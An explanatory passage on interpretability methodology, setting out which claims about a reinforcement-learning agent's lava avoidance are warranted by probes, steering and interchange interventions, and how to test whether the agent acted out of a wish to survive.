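Researchers often word their results more strongly than their methods allow. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that 53.5% could be read as saying more than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper used "encodes" or "the circuit" to describe a patching result. The figure is rough, because language models labelled the claims and humans checked only some of the labels, and it falls to 47% if conventional phrasing is not counted as overstatement.

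The table gives the strongest sentence about the lava that each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | Strongest supported sentence |
|---|---|
| A probe reads $D$ from the latent state, and nobody has intervened | "When the agent turned, one could tell from its internal state that stepping forward would be fatal." |
| Steering along a direction changes the action | "Pushing the agent's internal state in this direction makes it turn in the situations we tried." |
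| Interchange interventions pass on unseen pairs | "In situations like these, whether the agent turns generally depends on an internal state that acts like a forecast of death." |
| The account also beats its rivals, and the local test passes | "On this occasion the agent turned because it was predicting death. Otherwise it would have walked on." |

A probe can find information in an agent's internal states, but the agent may never use it, so a description of the result should avoid "represents" and "knows". Steering shows only a means of control, because the added vector may create a state that the agent never reaches by itself. Interchange interventions copy values from the agent's own runs, so they can support a claim about how it normally decides. That claim should be qualified with "generally" until someone has run the local test on the decision in question.

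If the local test fails but setting $D$ and $G$ to 0 together makes the agent walk on, the experimenter should name both reasons and drop "otherwise it would have walked on". If the forecast switched off the goal signal, "because it was predicting death" is correct, even though the agent would also have turned without the forecast. In each case "predicting" refers to the agent's state as it moves, so the imagined deaths that shaped DreamerV3's actor during training do not make the explanation true.

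Even the last row of the table doesn't establish what the variable represents. The experimenter labeled it "death", but an internal state representing "the episode ends" would pass the same tests unless the sources included a harmless ending, such as an exit door.

The evidence also covers only the recorded turn and situations like those in the test. Joshi and colleagues point to steering vectors and edits to language models that worked on the original prompts but failed on new ones. Similarly, an agent that turned at lava because it predicted death may turn at a pool of acid to reach its goal, or not turn at all.

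"It wanted to survive" is a stronger claim still. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the outcomes that gave the agent a reason for choosing its policy. The lava tests change a forecast and record the move, so they don't show which outcome provided the reason. An agent that avoids lava only to get the goal's reward would pass every test in the table. An experimenter could separate the two reasons with a map on which every remaining step reduces the total reward, so that dying early loses the least. The experimenter would first check that the agent's critic predicts this loss. If the agent then walked into the lava while still forecasting death, survival was probably not its reason for turning away in the earlier tests.
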